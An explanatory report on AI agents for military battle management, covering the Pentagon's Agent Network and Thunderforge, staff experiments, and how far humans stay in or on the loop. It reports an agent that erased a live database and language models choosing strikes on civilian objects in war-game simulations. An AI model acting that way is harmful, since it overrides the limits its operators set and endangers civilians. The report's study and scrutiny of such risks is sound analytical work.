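# AI agents for battle management: what they would do at each level of command, how people could control them, and who answers for them

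## What a battle management agent is and where it would sit in the chain of command

A battle management agent is a computer program that helps a military commander or staff run a fight. A person gives the program a goal, such as watching for enemy missile launchers in a region, and the program chooses its own steps, information sources and tools. The agents that armed forces are now buying run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In June 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War) launched Agent Network, a programme to supply such agents to commanders around the world.

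### Command, control and the three echelons

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over the forces assigned to a mission. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from US doctrine. Command sets the intent and starting conditions of an operation, and control modifies those conditions as the situation changes. The definition does not specify who performs either function, so the paper can describe work moving from a staff officer to a program without first settling whether doctrine permits it.

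Battle management is the part of command and control that involves tracking a fight as it happens and matching sensors, weapons and units to tasks. An air defence officer who sees four aircraft approaching a city and assigns a missile battery to each is doing battle management, while the general who decided to defend that city rather than another was exercising command.

Armed forces divide this work among levels, or echelons. Suppose that a hostile state starts attacking merchant ships in a strait. At the strategic level, national leaders and the commands responsible for whole theatres decide whether the navy will escort merchant ships at all and whether it may strike launch sites on the shore. At the operational level, the headquarters running the campaign might put eight destroyers on escort duty and keep two back to protect a port. At the tactical level, where units are in contact with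 the enemy, a destroyer's captain who sees a fast object closing on the radar has to decide whether it is a missile and whether to fire. The time available for a decision shrinks from days at the strategic level to hours at the operational level and seconds at the tactical level.

The captain's decision is one step in a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A kill chain often involves more than one level of command. For example, analysts at a theatre headquarters may find a launcher in satellite images, an operational staff may assign aircraft to it, and a pilot may attack it.

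Much of the case for agents rests on getting through such sequences faster. Officers commonly describe decision-making with the "OODA loop" of the American strategist John Boyd (observe, orient, decide, act), in which the side that completes the cycle faster gains an advantage. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), written for Scale AI, a company that sells agents to the Pentagon, applies the idea to planning. It contends that American staffs still take two years to produce operational plans that are often obsolete by the time they are printed. Its proposed remedy includes agents that run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions, and agents that immediately direct a better sensor to look when a crude one picks up something odd. These are the company's descriptions of what it is building, not results.

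Richard and colleagues point out that Boyd's loop follows a single decision-maker and leaves out who may authorise what, how echelons interact and where information flows. They fill those gaps with a scheme that David Alberts and Richard Hayes published in 2006, which describes any command arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. Introducing agents changes all three, often without anyone in the organisation having decided to change them. For example, an agent that picks which sources to query has taken over a small decision right, because its choice determines what information the commander reasons from.

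### How an agent works

Computers have helped manage battles since the late 1950s, when the US Air Force's SAGE network began combining radar reports and calculating intercept courses for fighters. The Navy's Aegis system has tracked and prioritised threats to ships since the 1980s. Engineers built both systems to carry out fixed procedures, and officers decided what to do with the output. Project Maven began in 2017 as a programme to label objects in drone imagery and has since grown. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* describes it as the main AI operating system of the US military.

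Unlike a display, a classifier or a chatbot, an agent uses its output as the input to a further step that it selects itself, and it continues until it has met the goal or reached a point where a person must decide. A display shows where the staff believes friendly and hostile units are, and an officer works out the next step. A classifier gives each input one label, such as "truck" or "launcher" for a photograph. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one.

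In the convoy campaign, one full turn of this loop begins when an operational staff officer types a goal into the **operator interface**, the channel through which people direct the software, see what it is doing and override it. The goal is to keep two escorts with every convoy for the next three days and to propose a change if that becomes doubtful. The **orchestrator**, a control loop that breaks up and sequences tasks, passes the goal to the **model**, the language model that interprets and reasons. The model returns a plan to check the condition of each destroyer, compare it with the sailing schedule and look for gaps.

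The orchestrator then searches the maintenance records with one of the agent's **tools**, which are the outside programs, databases and sensors that the agent has permission to use. One destroyer has a generator fault and needs thirty hours of repairs, so the model revises the plan to include finding a replacement. The orchestrator gives parts of this new task to two **subagents**. One calculates fuel and transit times for the ships within reach, and the other examines what each of those ships would leave unprotected. Both report back in ordinary prose. The fault and the rejected alternatives go into **memory**, so that the officer who takes over the next watch has them. The two remaining options are to delay a convoy by six hours or to take a destroyer from the port. Either would need an order that the agent has no permission to issue, so it stops and requests a decision. If the repair had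 fitted into the schedule, the agent would have reported that and stopped without requesting one.

The names of the parts follow a generic design that Richard and colleagues drew from the technical literature, though they caution that a fielded system may look different. They also treat agency as a matter of degree. A program has more agency the more it pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions, acts on its surroundings without a person in between, and adapts to unforeseen events. In the convoy case, the software consulted the maintenance records without being told to. That initiative makes an agent useful to an overworked staff, but it also prevents them from listing beforehand everything the agent might do.

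The model, the agent and the deployed system are different things. The model is the language model alone. The agent is the model together with its orchestrator, memory and tools. The deployed system is the agents and the people who work with them, inside a particular headquarters with its own habits and lines of authority. A model's high score on an examination is evidence about the model, but it is weak evidence of how the deployed system will perform, including whether a watch officer at three in the morning will notice that a subagent used last week's port schedule.

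Opinions differ on how far to trust the reasoning in the middle of the loop. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, who argued in July 2025 that a language model can perform only so many operations for each token, or fragment of a word, that it handles, and that it will make things up if a task needs more computation than that. This limit applies most directly to what the model computes by itself. In the convoy case, a conventional program can calculate the transit times, and the model needs only to call it correctly and read the answer. But no such program can establish that a port is safe with one ship fewer, so the staff must rely on the model's judgement or their own. Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, told the outlet that he had watched agents compress weeks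 of analysts' work into an afternoon, but he also worried about agents that proceed confidently after a mistake, and mentioned one that erased a company's live database.

### Semi-autonomous, in the loop and on the loop

Three expressions recur in every discussion of military AI, and they cause trouble because people coined them for weapons.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than all tanks of a given model. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some autonomous systems are operator-supervised, which means they are designed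 so that a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A semi-autonomous agent takes some steps on its own and stops for a human decision at others. The convoy agent, for example, searches records, starts subagents and discards options on its own, but stops before anything that requires an order. It is not a semi-autonomous weapon system, because it does not engage targets, and the directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The directive's safeguards for human judgement over the use of force therefore do not apply to the convoy agent, even though its advice may determine which ship is in the path of a missile.

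A person is *in the loop* when nothing happens until that person approves, and *on the loop* when the system proceeds unless a supervising person stops it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches the phrases roughly to the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories. For agents the same phrases have to attach to single steps:

| Human role | Weapon under Directive 3000.09 | Step by a battle management agent |
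|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous: engages only what an operator has selected | Drafts an order that goes out only when an officer approves it |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous: selects and engages, but an operator can intervene | Redirects a surveillance drone unless an officer cancels within a minute |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous, without supervision: selects and engages with no further operator input | Searches a database and updates its memory with nobody checking each search |

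One agent may pass through all three rows during a single task, so an assurance that "a human is in the loop" is incomplete until someone specifies at which step.

The technology doesn't settle which row applies, either. Just Security cites the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, operators still make the final call on each engagement, which puts them in the loop. US Army Cyber Command is making similar choices about software. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports how its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described the process at a conference in October 2026. For each task, his staff ask whether to let an agent do it alone or have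 a person check it, and they give the agent more freedom as it proves reliable. He said that all of the work still had a human in the loop at the time. These agents operate, defend and attack computer networks, so they are not battle management agents, but they show that "semi-autonomous" in practice means granting freedom step by step.

Software that proposes targets is hard to classify under the directive. A weapon system can cue potential targets to an operator and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as the operator keeps control over the selection. But the same function might run in headquarters software that serves dozens of different weapons. Whether that software is part of a weapon system depends on the definition of "weapon system", which the directive leaves to a separate Pentagon dictionary. Just Security finds it unclear where agents that plan and propose courses of action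 (complete options for carrying out a mission) would fall. The White House has ordered the Pentagon to review the directive, so these classifications may change.

### Agent Network

Agent Network began with a memorandum on AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth addressed to the Pentagon's leadership on 9 January 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it as one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day. Hegseth followed them with a speech three days later. The strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) set out the department's aim of becoming an "AI-first" fighting force and named seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single accountable leader. Agent Network, the second project, is to develop and experiment with agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain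 execution".

That phrase covers most of the chain of command. Operational headquarters and the theatre commands above them plan campaigns, while tactical units usually carry out the last steps of a kill chain. Hegseth gave all seven projects six months to produce a first demonstration by military users, with monthly progress reports to his deputy.

Other orders in the memorandum affect how the agents will be updated, tested and used. Hegseth wants the military to have new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, so the model inside an agent could change several times a year. He lists testing and certification among the areas in which the department must remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use". He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect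 alignment", where alignment means the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. The memorandum gives no evidence for this judgment, which rests on the premise that military AI is a race in which speed wins.

The Pentagon announced the launch on 25 June 2026, two weeks before the six months ran out. According to the Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work in partnership with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command. All three are theatre commands, which sit near the top of the chain of command. The agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds".

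The release names two suppliers. Palantir Technologies makes the Maven Smart System, the targeting and command platform that Agent Network builds on. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that the platform has more than 100,000 users. Lumbra, a newer company run by military and intelligence veterans, provides the orchestration technology, which divides work among agents. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that the first uses would be military decision-making and "predictive targeting". It also described an ambition to offer agents through one common network so that each unit doesn't have to build its own.

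The Pentagon has committed that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The commitment depends heavily on the word "select". In Directive 3000.09, target selection means identifying an individual target or specific group for engagement. If an agent sifts two thousand objects and presents three to an officer, who chooses one, the officer has formally made the selection, but the agent has determined which 1,997 objects the officer never considered. The commitment is compatible with that arrangement, and also with a more modest one in which staff nominate the targets and agents only gather facts about them. MeriTalk summarised the Pentagon's plan as keeping people in "supervisory roles". That phrase, which is MeriTalk's own, fits a human on the loop at least as well as one in the loop.

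Agents are also entering the armed forces outside this programme, through individual units and offices. A Pentagon task force builds them with units, and in November its leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick, described one that prepares spot reports (brief messages about an event just observed). He said it had cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. His team built it for officials handling security at the football World Cup, not for combat, and he gave no figures on errors. A defence intelligence security official with no direct part in Agent Network told Defense One that many offices were starting to deploy agents and that tracking how each one performs was a major challenge. The official expected governing all of them to be nearly impossible.

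Little is publicly known about Agent Network itself. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" at the launch but published no test results. The release also omitted the value of the contracts, which language models the agents use, when units would receive them, and the steps at which an agent must stop and wait for a person. No later official account of the programme had come to light by December 2026.

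## Strategic and operational levels: planning campaigns, allocating forces and advising in a crisis

Headquarters above the tactical level mostly produce plans, allocations of forces and advice to political leaders. Their staffs have more time than units in combat, and someone still has to approve the documents they produce. This may make planning a safer place to start using agents, but a plan can commit thousands of people at once, and a mistake in it may go unnoticed until units have moved.

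### From an objective to three options

In the earlier example of the strait campaign, now with invented numbers, the theatre commander wants merchant traffic back to twenty ships a day within thirty days. The planning agent at the operational headquarters starts with this objective and three other kinds of input. Intelligence reports place twelve missile launchers along the hostile coast. The force status report lists sixty missiles for hitting land targets, with forty more due on day 12. The constraints are that no strike may land more than ten kilometres inland and that the fleet must always keep twenty missiles in reserve.

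The orchestrator divides the problem among three subagents. The collection subagent decides where the drones should look, the strike subagent works out how to destroy the launchers, and the supply subagent checks fuel and ammunition. The strike subagent allows four missiles per launcher, or forty-eight in all, but the supply subagent finds only forty available before day 12 because of the reserve. The fleet can therefore hit ten launchers now or all twelve later. Richard and colleagues warn that individually valid outputs may conflict when a system combines them, so the orchestrator needs a rule for spotting and settling such conflicts.

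*Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a similar exchange for a land battle. An intelligence agent sends its estimate of what the enemy will do straight to a fires agent, which picks areas to target, checks them against munitions stocks and drafts the firing tasks.

The agent next generates courses of action by combining choices. Four convoy patterns, three strike timings (never, now or on day 12) and five search plans for the drones make sixty combinations. Twenty-two of them break a constraint, so the agent drops them. It runs 500 simulations of each of the remaining thirty-eight. In each run, it draws new values for things nobody knows exactly, such as how often a ship's defences stop a missile, and records whether traffic recovers in time.

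A human staff can play out only a few plans by hand. Traditionally, a commander asks for about three, and officers test each one against an imagined enemy. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University promises to run thousands of variations on a desktop computer instead, according to RealClearWire (2025).

But more runs reduce only the error that comes from chance. If a plan succeeds in 82% of 500 runs, chance makes that figure uncertain by about 1.7 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.82 × 0.18 / 500)). A hundred times as many runs would cut the uncertainty to 0.17 points. But if the simulation assumes twelve launchers are hidden on the coast and there are actually twenty, all 50,000 runs share the mistake, and the headquarters gets a precise but wrong estimate. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), an article on exercises at the US Army War College, also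 warns that simulations that start from bad or missing data risk teaching the wrong lesson.

To rank the remaining options, the agent needs a formula that trades off one goal against another. Suppose it scores each option as *p* − *w* × *e*, where *p* is the chance of reopening the strait in time, *e* is the risk of a wider war, from 0 to 1, and *w* is how much that risk counts.

| Course of action | *p* | *e* | Score if *w* = 0.5 | Score if *w* = 0.7 |
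|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike ten launchers now | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Strike all twelve on day 12 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.565 | 0.495 |
| Convoys only, no strikes | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Striking now ranks first until *w* reaches 0.6, above which convoys alone do better. The weight expresses how much risk of war a government will accept for open sea lanes, which is a political question. If an engineer fixed the weight months earlier, or the model inferred it from the wording of the objective, nobody with authority has answered that question. The value of *e* is also weak, because a simulation of missiles and ships can estimate *p* but cannot predict how a hostile government will react to an attack on its coast. A person or the language model has to estimate that reaction.

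The commander sees three courses of action, with their scores, a map and a page of explanation. Of the fifty-seven discarded combinations, thirty-five scored too low and twenty-two broke a constraint. The twenty-two may matter more, because a commander might be willing to use some of the missile reserve for a much better plan, or to ask superiors for permission to strike further inland. An experienced staff officer would know to raise these options, but unless the designers provided for this, the agent will have treated a negotiable limit as a fixed one. Other facts can also fail to reach the commander, such as the clash over ammunition, or that analysts last saw seven of the twelve launchers more than a week ago.

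Every headquarters condenses what it knows before briefing the commander. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) counts this as a strength, and proposes that AI condense field data on its way up the chain of command and guidance on its way down, with different levels usefully knowing different things. This works only if the condensed version keeps what matters. A commander can ask a human staff officer why he or she rejected an option, but an agent's reason survives only if the software logged it at the time. An explanation that the model composes afterwards may be no more than a plausible reconstruction. Jensen and Strohmeyer, who favour agents, recall the adage that plans are worthless but planning is priceless, and concede that agents also put at risk what officers learn from the painful work of making a plan.

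On day 4 a drone finds several launchers that have moved inland, beyond the ten-kilometre limit. The agent updates its inputs and reruns the simulations. Striking now succeeds in only 60% of runs, so using convoys alone becomes the top-ranked option. The headquarters has a revised plan within minutes, whereas a human staff might have needed a day. Tadross and Jonker, writing for Scale AI, promise "living plans" that "self-heal as the battlefield changes".

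But the ships have already sailed on the earlier version, and a destroyer may need hours to turn back. The ranking formula therefore needs to penalize changes to orders already under way. Otherwise the headquarters could reverse its orders faster than its units can carry them out.

Tadross and Jonker also want to move commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and they say commanders would no longer have to review every data packet. Theatre commanders already leave that work to their staffs. The harder question is whether approval given on day 1 is enough for the day 4 plan to take effect.

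### Reallocating forces across a theatre

In March 2026, Bob Stephenson, director of requirements and resources at US Indo-Pacific Command, explained that moving forces is hard because the tasks involved affect one another. A ship on its way to launch a missile needs enough fuel to get there and perhaps more when it gets back. Someone also has to know the state of the launcher and the weapon, and arrange a reload. Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* (2026) reported that his headquarters was trying to build "agentic workflows" to handle such linked tasks at scale.

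An allocation agent would keep one list of units, with their location, readiness and current task, and another of subordinate commanders' requests, with priorities. When a ship breaks down, the agent would search for the reassignment that leaves the least unmet demand, weighted by priority and adjusted for time lost in transit. In the strait, it might propose sending one of the two destroyers at the port to the convoys and covering the port with a missile battery from a neighbouring country. This would leave the officer defending the port worse off, so a useful proposal would also set out who loses what. Only a commander with authority over both the port and the convoys can decide whether to accept that loss.

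Reserves are the hard part of allocating forces. Commanders hold them because they distrust forecasts, including their own. A ship held back against surprise has no current task, so a formula based on unmet demand will count it as spare. The agent will keep the ship in reserve only if someone has assigned a value to doing so.

Routine supply and air planning may suit agents better, since the tasks recur and errors soon become visible. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how ammunition is resupplied to Army artillery and missile units and how aircraft are assigned to each day's missions, a process for which the US military has kept a 72-hour planning timeline for decades. From these two case studies, it projects that decision-support systems could make both processes faster and more flexible, with fewer people and no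 loss of quality.

Some of this work has now been done in wartime. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reported in November that technical experts had worked beside operators at US Transportation Command during the war with Iran and had prototyped dozens of apps. That number is evidence of demand, but it does not show whether anyone made better allocations with the apps.

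### Thunderforge

The Pentagon's best-documented attempt at a planning agent is Thunderforge. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, announced a prototype contract with Scale AI on 5 March 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2025), Scale AI was to supply the agents, Anduril its Lattice software, and Microsoft a large language model. Lattice combines data from drones and other sensors. The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, for what the unit called "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment" (quoted in Defense One, 2025). The unit did not disclose the contract's value.

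According to officials' statements collected in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), Thunderforge is meant to take in large volumes of operational data, draft plans and orders, and automatically simulate courses of action, with human oversight built in. The roadmap extends to all US combatant commands.

Indo-Pacific Command planned to try Thunderforge in the second half of its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Stephenson said in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) that the command had already run one exercise with online AI tools. The next phase, which had not yet taken place, would add Thunderforge's simulation and its assessment of courses of action.

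Scale AI claims that its agents make planning 36% faster. The figure comes from its *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on Defense One's site that advertises "real-world results" from Thunderforge. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that attributes its account to Breaking Defense, adds that an unnamed "leading defense research organization" did the testing and that the output was at least as good as that of control groups.

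The digest and the advertisement also differ on what became faster. In the digest, planning teams took 36% less time to finish *mission analysis*, the early stage in which a staff works out what its task requires and what limits apply. In the advertisement, the 36% cut applies to "strategic and operational planning time", which would also cover developing and comparing courses of action and writing the orders. The company has not published the study, so the number of teams, their experience and the grading method are unknown, and the figure remains a supplier's claim.

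### What the staff exercises found

Jensen and Strohmeyer asked what kind of headquarters would suit such agents. They argue that today's staff sections (intelligence, operations, logistics and so on) descend from Napoleon's army and have grown cumbersome as forces added people to manage complexity. They drew three alternatives from sociological theories of how people share knowledge and tested them against campaigns described in Chinese military doctrine: a blockade (typically of Taiwan), a missile and air bombardment, and a landing.

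| Design | How it works | Main weakness | Blockade | Bombardment | Landing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Each small staff section has its own agent, and the agents exchange data | Fails if the links between agents break | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | Rival groups of agents each produce a whole plan, and a person chooses | Depends on that person asking the right questions | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
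| Adaptive | A small staff directs a planning agent, and operations agents keep revising its plans | Constant revision may split the effort and overload people | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

Language models produced these scores. The researchers loaded more than 200 texts, including US and Chinese doctrine, into Scale AI's Donovan platform and gave identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models described how each staff would fare and then graded it, producing ninety scores per design. About ten experienced officers discussed the models' output in each of three workshops.

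The averages therefore show which written description three language models preferred. No staff of any design planned an operation, and the models did not grade the existing kind of staff. Yet the report lists as a key finding that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" than larger traditional ones, which the experiment could not test. The report also describes the differences as statistically significant, but the ninety answers are far from independent because they came from three models given the same prompts.

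The Adaptive Staff's published overall score of 4.39 is also inconsistent with its three scenario averages, which have a mean of 4.23. For the other two designs, the overall scores match the scenario averages. Jensen and Strohmeyer summarise the Adaptive Staff as the winner across all scenarios, but the Relational Staff scored higher in the landing scenario.

The authors call the results "only illustrative" and ask for several years of war games to compare designs properly, which is a fair assessment of their evidence. Their interests are also relevant. On its summary page, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, CSIS credits funding from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which now leads Agent Network. Strohmeyer is director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI.

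Wilcox and Metcalf's evidence, by contrast, comes from real officers but includes no scores. On 18 July 2025 a team on a course for theatre army staff played a game set in the Pacific, with access to Donovan, software running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the use of AI because of what they had seen in earlier exercises, but the team turned to it as soon as the organisers allowed it. Donovan produced a plan that looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The team realised this half an hour into play, yet one member still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call this anchoring, or clinging to the first answer one has seen. They judge that it delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

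The supply subagent in the strait is meant to catch that kind of error. A system that checks plans against a stock database should make fewer such mistakes than a chatbot answering from a prompt. Wilcox and Metcalf doubt that this is enough. They cite earlier trials with theatre staff officers in which language models lacked reliable calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory, and they argue that agents string together tasks that the models cannot do reliably one at a time. Conventional software can supply the calculation and the maps. Anchoring is harder to fix through engineering because it depends on the people, and a more polished plan may make it worse. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and the game had no comparison team to show how often officers cling to a colleague's bad plan.

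Other trials did include comparisons, mostly of speed. In one reported by Small Wars Journal (2026), fourteen students did a mission analysis by standard methods while two others built agents for the task on a Palantir platform. The researchers offer their findings as a blueprint for faster mission analysis. But the groups differed in size and tools, so the comparison cannot show how much the agents contributed.

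The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called DASH. After the first, it announced that AI tools had made a command staff's decisions seven times faster, Breaking Defense reported. The second, according to Air University, compared people working with and without the tools, and measured quality as well as speed and quantity. Some of the fast plans were not viable. An official told Breaking Defense (2025) that developers had two weeks to write the software, which was too little time to build in all the checks. The official expected later versions to have a lower error rate. An organiser told Breaking Defense (2026) that none of the six tools in a later round was ready for operational use or could replace human planners on its own. The Air Force intends to use them as components of a larger command system.

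The argument for planning agents does not depend on any of these figures. Jensen and Strohmeyer point out that Chinese doctrine aims to paralyse an opponent's decision-making, and that a staff which can't disperse and reconstitute itself might not survive the opening salvo. A headquarters of thirty people is easier to hide and move than one of three hundred. If agents take over the routine collation, the remaining officers may have more time to think about the enemy. Simulation can also expose a weakness in a favoured plan that staff were reluctant to raise. Campaigns tend to depart from their plans in the first week, and a staff that can replan in an hour then has more options than a slower one.

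These gains depend on the network, however. A headquarters that has cut its staff to thirty has few people to take over when jamming breaks the links and leaves the agents working from old data. In their bombardment scenario, Jensen and Strohmeyer consider Chinese forces jamming data flows or feeding in false target recommendations, and they want officers trained to take control when networks degrade. Such officers need practice in planning by hand, but they would get less of it if agents did the planning. A later article in The Conversation (2025) argues for agents but also calls for stress tests against cyber and electronic attack and a dramatic change in officers' education.

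### Advice on escalation

In the planning example, the risk of a wider war entered the formula as a single number, which language models may end up supplying. The Pentagon has been interested in testing them on such problems since at least July 2023, when Bloomberg, cited by Drinkall, reported that the department was evaluating language models in simulated conflicts. Strohmeyer, then a colonel, said the military could deploy them "in the very near term".

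Drinkall, at the Oxford Internet Institute, built a test of how models choose targets once a crisis has turned violent. Models play nations over many simulated days and select actions from a fixed catalogue. A component called a world model also receives a daily prompt. He ran ninety simulations with GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1, and set the conflict in three regions.

He measured how often a model targets civilian objects and how often it targets dual-use objects, which serve both civilian and military purposes. He also measured the average and maximum of what he calls the simulated non-combatant casualty value, a measure of how much civilian harm a model tolerates in the strikes it selects.

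All three models targeted civilian objects, which the law of armed conflict forbids, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and a casualty value of 28.4, while Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90 strikes and a casualty value of 17.6. Across the models, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

The rise has at least two possible explanations. The models may become more tolerant of harm as a crisis continues, or earlier moves may create harsher situations that call for harsher replies. Drinkall compared the models with one another, so the results don't show whether human players would have done better. The models are also no longer new, and he tested them as released, without adapting them for military use. He says that the test does not predict how a proprietary military system would behave and that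 such crises rarely have a single right answer. The most useful result is that one model chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as another on the same test.

In this game a model's choice takes effect at once, unlike an adviser's recommendation. Drinkall distinguishes between a chatbot that advises, a system that suggests courses of action but cannot execute them, and an agent with authority to act. His simulations resemble the third, while Thunderforge and Agent Network, as officials describe them, fit the second.

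The game's results apply only partly to an agent that advises people. A model that readily selects strikes on civilian objects will probably also suggest them, and it may leave out milder options that a staff would have wanted to see. The game's rate of bad outcomes does not carry over, because staff can reject suggestions. If an agent includes an unlawful strike in 20 of every 100 sets of options and the staff reject it nine times out of ten, two get through. Software that removes protected sites from the list beforehand would lower that number further. Having people make the decisions may also interrupt the upward drift over a long game, since each new turn then starts from a human choice.

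How reliably staffs reject bad advice is therefore as important as the quality of the advice, but there is much less evidence about it. Wilcox and Metcalf describe an exercise on 1 July 2025 in which Army strategists on a basic course worked out a US policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack, with a recommendation from an AI system. The policy they chose was far less aggressive than the system's first proposal. The students may have corrected the system, but they might have chosen an even milder policy without it. The exercise had no group without AI, so it cannot show which is true, and the Pacific game later that month shows that a first suggestion can have a lasting influence.

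Wilcox and Metcalf give more weight to the fact that neither the students nor the machine mentioned Taiwan in the same exercise. The facilitator remarked that students had been leaving Taiwan out ever since it stopped being a popular topic in the news. Wilcox and Metcalf see the omission as a failure of abductive reasoning, the ability to think of an explanation or factor that nothing in the material suggests. They believe that generative AI lacks this ability by design and that no amount of prompting will help.

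A single exercise with one model cannot support a claim that broad, and the human participants missed Taiwan too. Still, an AI adviser that works only from the scenario and the staff's own papers may overlook the same things as the staff and make them more confident that they have covered everything. A planner could ask a separate agent to list what the papers omit. The War College could test whether that agent would have listed Taiwan.

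Even advocates of agentic staffs see a particular need for human judgment at the start of a crisis. Jensen and Strohmeyer cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders as cases in which human discretion prevented escalation. They accept that the Adaptive Staff may miss subtle political signals, and they call the people who choose between rival plans in the Relational Staff an "irreplaceable safeguard" in the first, unstable phase of a blockade. They still recommend the Adaptive Staff overall, because it can move to decisive operations once the situation becomes clear. Someone would have to decide when it has become clear, under the time pressure that the agents are meant to relieve.

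A command may also have to switch AI models during a crisis. In March 2026, just after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, Stephenson asked an audience what happens when a command concentrates on one model and that model suddenly becomes unavailable. Indo-Pacific Command had integrated AI throughout its headquarters more than a year earlier. Stephenson said the command had been planning since September to become "model-neutral" and was now moving faster.

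Being able to swap models protects a headquarters from losing its tools, but Drinkall's results suggest that the replacement may have a different tolerance for civilian harm. He argues that choosing a model means choosing a legal and moral risk profile. Under the Pentagon's thirty-day target for adopting new models, that choice would come up repeatedly. Drinkall proposes his benchmark as a standard pre-deployment test, and a command could run the same crises on the old and new models before switching.

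## Tactical level: from sensor reports to strike options

Tactical units deal with particular objects, such as a boat, a radar or a vehicle parked under trees. A tactical officer may have only minutes to decide whether to fire and cannot recall a rocket after launch, whereas a theatre staff can usually correct a plan before anyone acts on it. Software already helps with most of the steps between a first sighting and a strike. Agents would take over some of the searching, reading and choosing that people still do between those steps.

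### One contact on the coast

In the strait campaign, again with invented details, the fleet has landed a rocket battery on an island. On the sixth night a drone films a long vehicle leaving the coast road and stopping in an orchard eight kilometres inland. It may be one of the twelve missile launchers, or a lorry whose driver has pulled over to sleep. An officer in the battery's command vehicle has to find out which it is.

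Current software can detect the vehicle. A recognition model scans the video, draws a box around it and attaches a label and a score. The US Army tried this in November 2025 at an exercise called Ivy Sting 2. Soldiers had spent the previous week training models to recognise "hulks", the old vehicles that artillery crews shoot at, according to Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025). An agent would also decide where to look. It might read in an intelligence summary that launcher crews have started hiding in orchards, and then run the recognition model over the last hour's video of every orchard near the road.

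A high score doesn't mean the vehicle is probably a launcher, because launchers are rare. Suppose the model flags 90% of launchers and 2% of lorries, and the coast has twelve launchers and 3,000 lorries. It will flag about eleven launchers and sixty lorries, so only about 15% of its alerts will be launchers. It will also miss about one launcher, and staff who rely on the alerts are unlikely to search video that produced no alert.

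Two more reports arrive. A listening station picks up a short radio transmission of a kind launcher crews use, and a coast-watcher writes, "Big truck, long load, nets over it, near the packing shed." Combining such reports into one estimate is called fusion. If the transmission is five times as likely with a launcher in the orchard as without one, the probability that a launcher is there rises from 15% to 47%. If the coast-watcher's description is also four times as likely with a launcher there as without one, the probability rises to 78%.

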